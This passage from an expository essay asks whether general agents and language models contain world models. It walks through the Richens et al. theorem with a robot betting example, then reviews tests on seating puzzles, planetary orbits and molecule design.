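A mathematical result approaches the question from the other side. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain an approximate transition function, which researchers can recover by watching what it does. They assume the following:

- The world has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and the agent has at least two actions.
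- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the complete state.
- The agent always makes the same choice when its history and its goal are the same.
- For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the door, then press the handle", or a choice between several sequences. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error of the recovered probability is at most

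√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 with goals of 101 steps and 0.02 with goals of 1,001 steps.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a version that suits a simple example. Suppose a robot tries to pick up a block and succeeds 70% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know this number gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. The robot can either press a green button and then succeed at most k times in its next ten tries, or press a red button and then succeed more than k times. The first button it presses commits it to that alternative.

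| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | green |

The researcher raises k from 0 to 10 and sees the robot switch from red to green at 7. A switch at 7 means the robot's success rate is between about 65% and 74%, and more tries would narrow the range. With δ = 0.1, an imperfect robot may choose the worse bet only if it is at least 90% as likely to succeed as the better one, so the robot makes no mistakes in this table. The researcher can recover the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every state and action.

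The theorem requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is best, and the same action is often best across a wide range of probabilities.

"Contain" here means only that the agent's choices carry the information. The agent need not use a transition function to make them. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, much as the tic-tac-toe table satisfied the definition based on transitions. But the result does cover the effects of actions, which Sutton and LeCun want a world model to cover and most probes leave out.

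### Whether language models meet the assumptions

Some of the theorem's assumptions can be relaxed. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, but Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that make random choices, as long as δ is below one half. He also extends it to worlds the agent can't fully observe, and shows that the agent has to be good at far fewer goals than the original statement requires. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the transition function with low average error even from agents that failed some goals completely.

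The real world violates other assumptions more seriously. An agent can't always get from one state to another, since a deleted file or a broken glass may be gone for good. The rules also change whenever a company redesigns its website. Most importantly, the theorem assumes a level of competence that nobody has established for language models. The reasoning models that failed at Tower of Hanoi puzzles in 2025 had a δ close to 1 for those goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that the requirement is unrealistic for any agent. They prove that an imperfect agent that acts only on the current state can't keep its failure rate below a fixed limit for goals of every length. But the proof doesn't apply to a language model, because it has its earlier steps in its input, while an agent of the kind they studied can't remember which steps it has completed.

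Lu and colleagues instead propose testing one transition at a time. A web task may depend on a single step, such as logging in, and an agent can predict exactly what that step does while being wrong about the rest of the site. They show that good performance on goals about one transition is enough to recover its probability. But their procedure checks the estimate against the true probability, so someone must already know the true probability.

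The theorem gives little support to Sutskever's argument, because it concerns agents that pursue goals, and a base model only predicts text. Reasoning models that act in games or on websites are better candidates for it. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come closest to what the theorem requires, since the games have fixed rules and Astra finished nearly all of them when it could keep its memory. But each game has only one kind of goal. Researchers could give a model several goals in the same game, including bets like the robot's, and see whether they can infer the game's actual rules from its choices.

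### General language models as predictors

Researchers have run similar but smaller tests on general language models. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues used logic puzzles about three people in three seats. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" implies the same seating as "Ann is in seat 1 and Carl is in seat 3", so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score, which measures this consistency, was only 21%. The best of the eight models tested, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights, scored 53%. All eight are now old, and none was a reasoning model.

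The 2025 paper on orbits tested the reasoning models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The prompt described the planet and its sun, but called the forces "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor.

The calculation is easy for someone who guesses what the numbers mean. In the published example, the outcome at coordinates (−26.06, −7.01) is about 0.0000291. Multiplying that by the squared distance from the sun, 728, gives 0.0212. Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other position gives the outcome there, for example 0.0000323 at (−20.28, −15.66). Newton's law was certainly in these models' training text, so the test shows that they failed to recognise when it applied or made mistakes in hundreds of calculations, not that they lacked the law. Vafa and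 colleagues tested only five solar systems per model, and a model that could run code would have avoided the arithmetic.

In *WMLLM*, Li, Ran and colleagues (2026) had a language model design molecules with several desirable properties and predict how each would score before a separate program evaluated it. The model's reward in reinforcement learning depended on both the accuracy of the prediction and the quality of the molecule. With 3,000 evaluations allowed, its best molecules scored 4.39 on average, compared with 4.21 for the best of six other methods. The margin is modest given how much both methods' results varied between runs. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of prediction, because the system had other advantages, including tools and several rounds of revision. The result shows that a language model's predictions can be part of a successful search, but not how accurate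 they are in general. From their review of earlier benchmarks, the researchers conclude that language models predict the next few steps well but become unreliable over longer sequences.

The networks for taxis, planets and Othello are a poor guide to how often a current language model would fail. Each was small and learned from one kind of data, without any explanation of it. A language model's training data includes text about Newton's law, city maps and the rules of board games. With tools, it can also look at a map or write a simulation, much as Astra did in the maze game.

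The finding about random walks may carry over better, because it concerns the data rather than the size of the network. Recipes, manuals and reports mostly describe procedures that went roughly as intended, like the efficient taxi routes. A model that has learned a procedure from them may predict the usual next step but fail to recover after an unusual one. When developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to use a computer, the training also includes the results of the model's own mistakes. This could help it learn to recover, as the random walks helped the navigation model.
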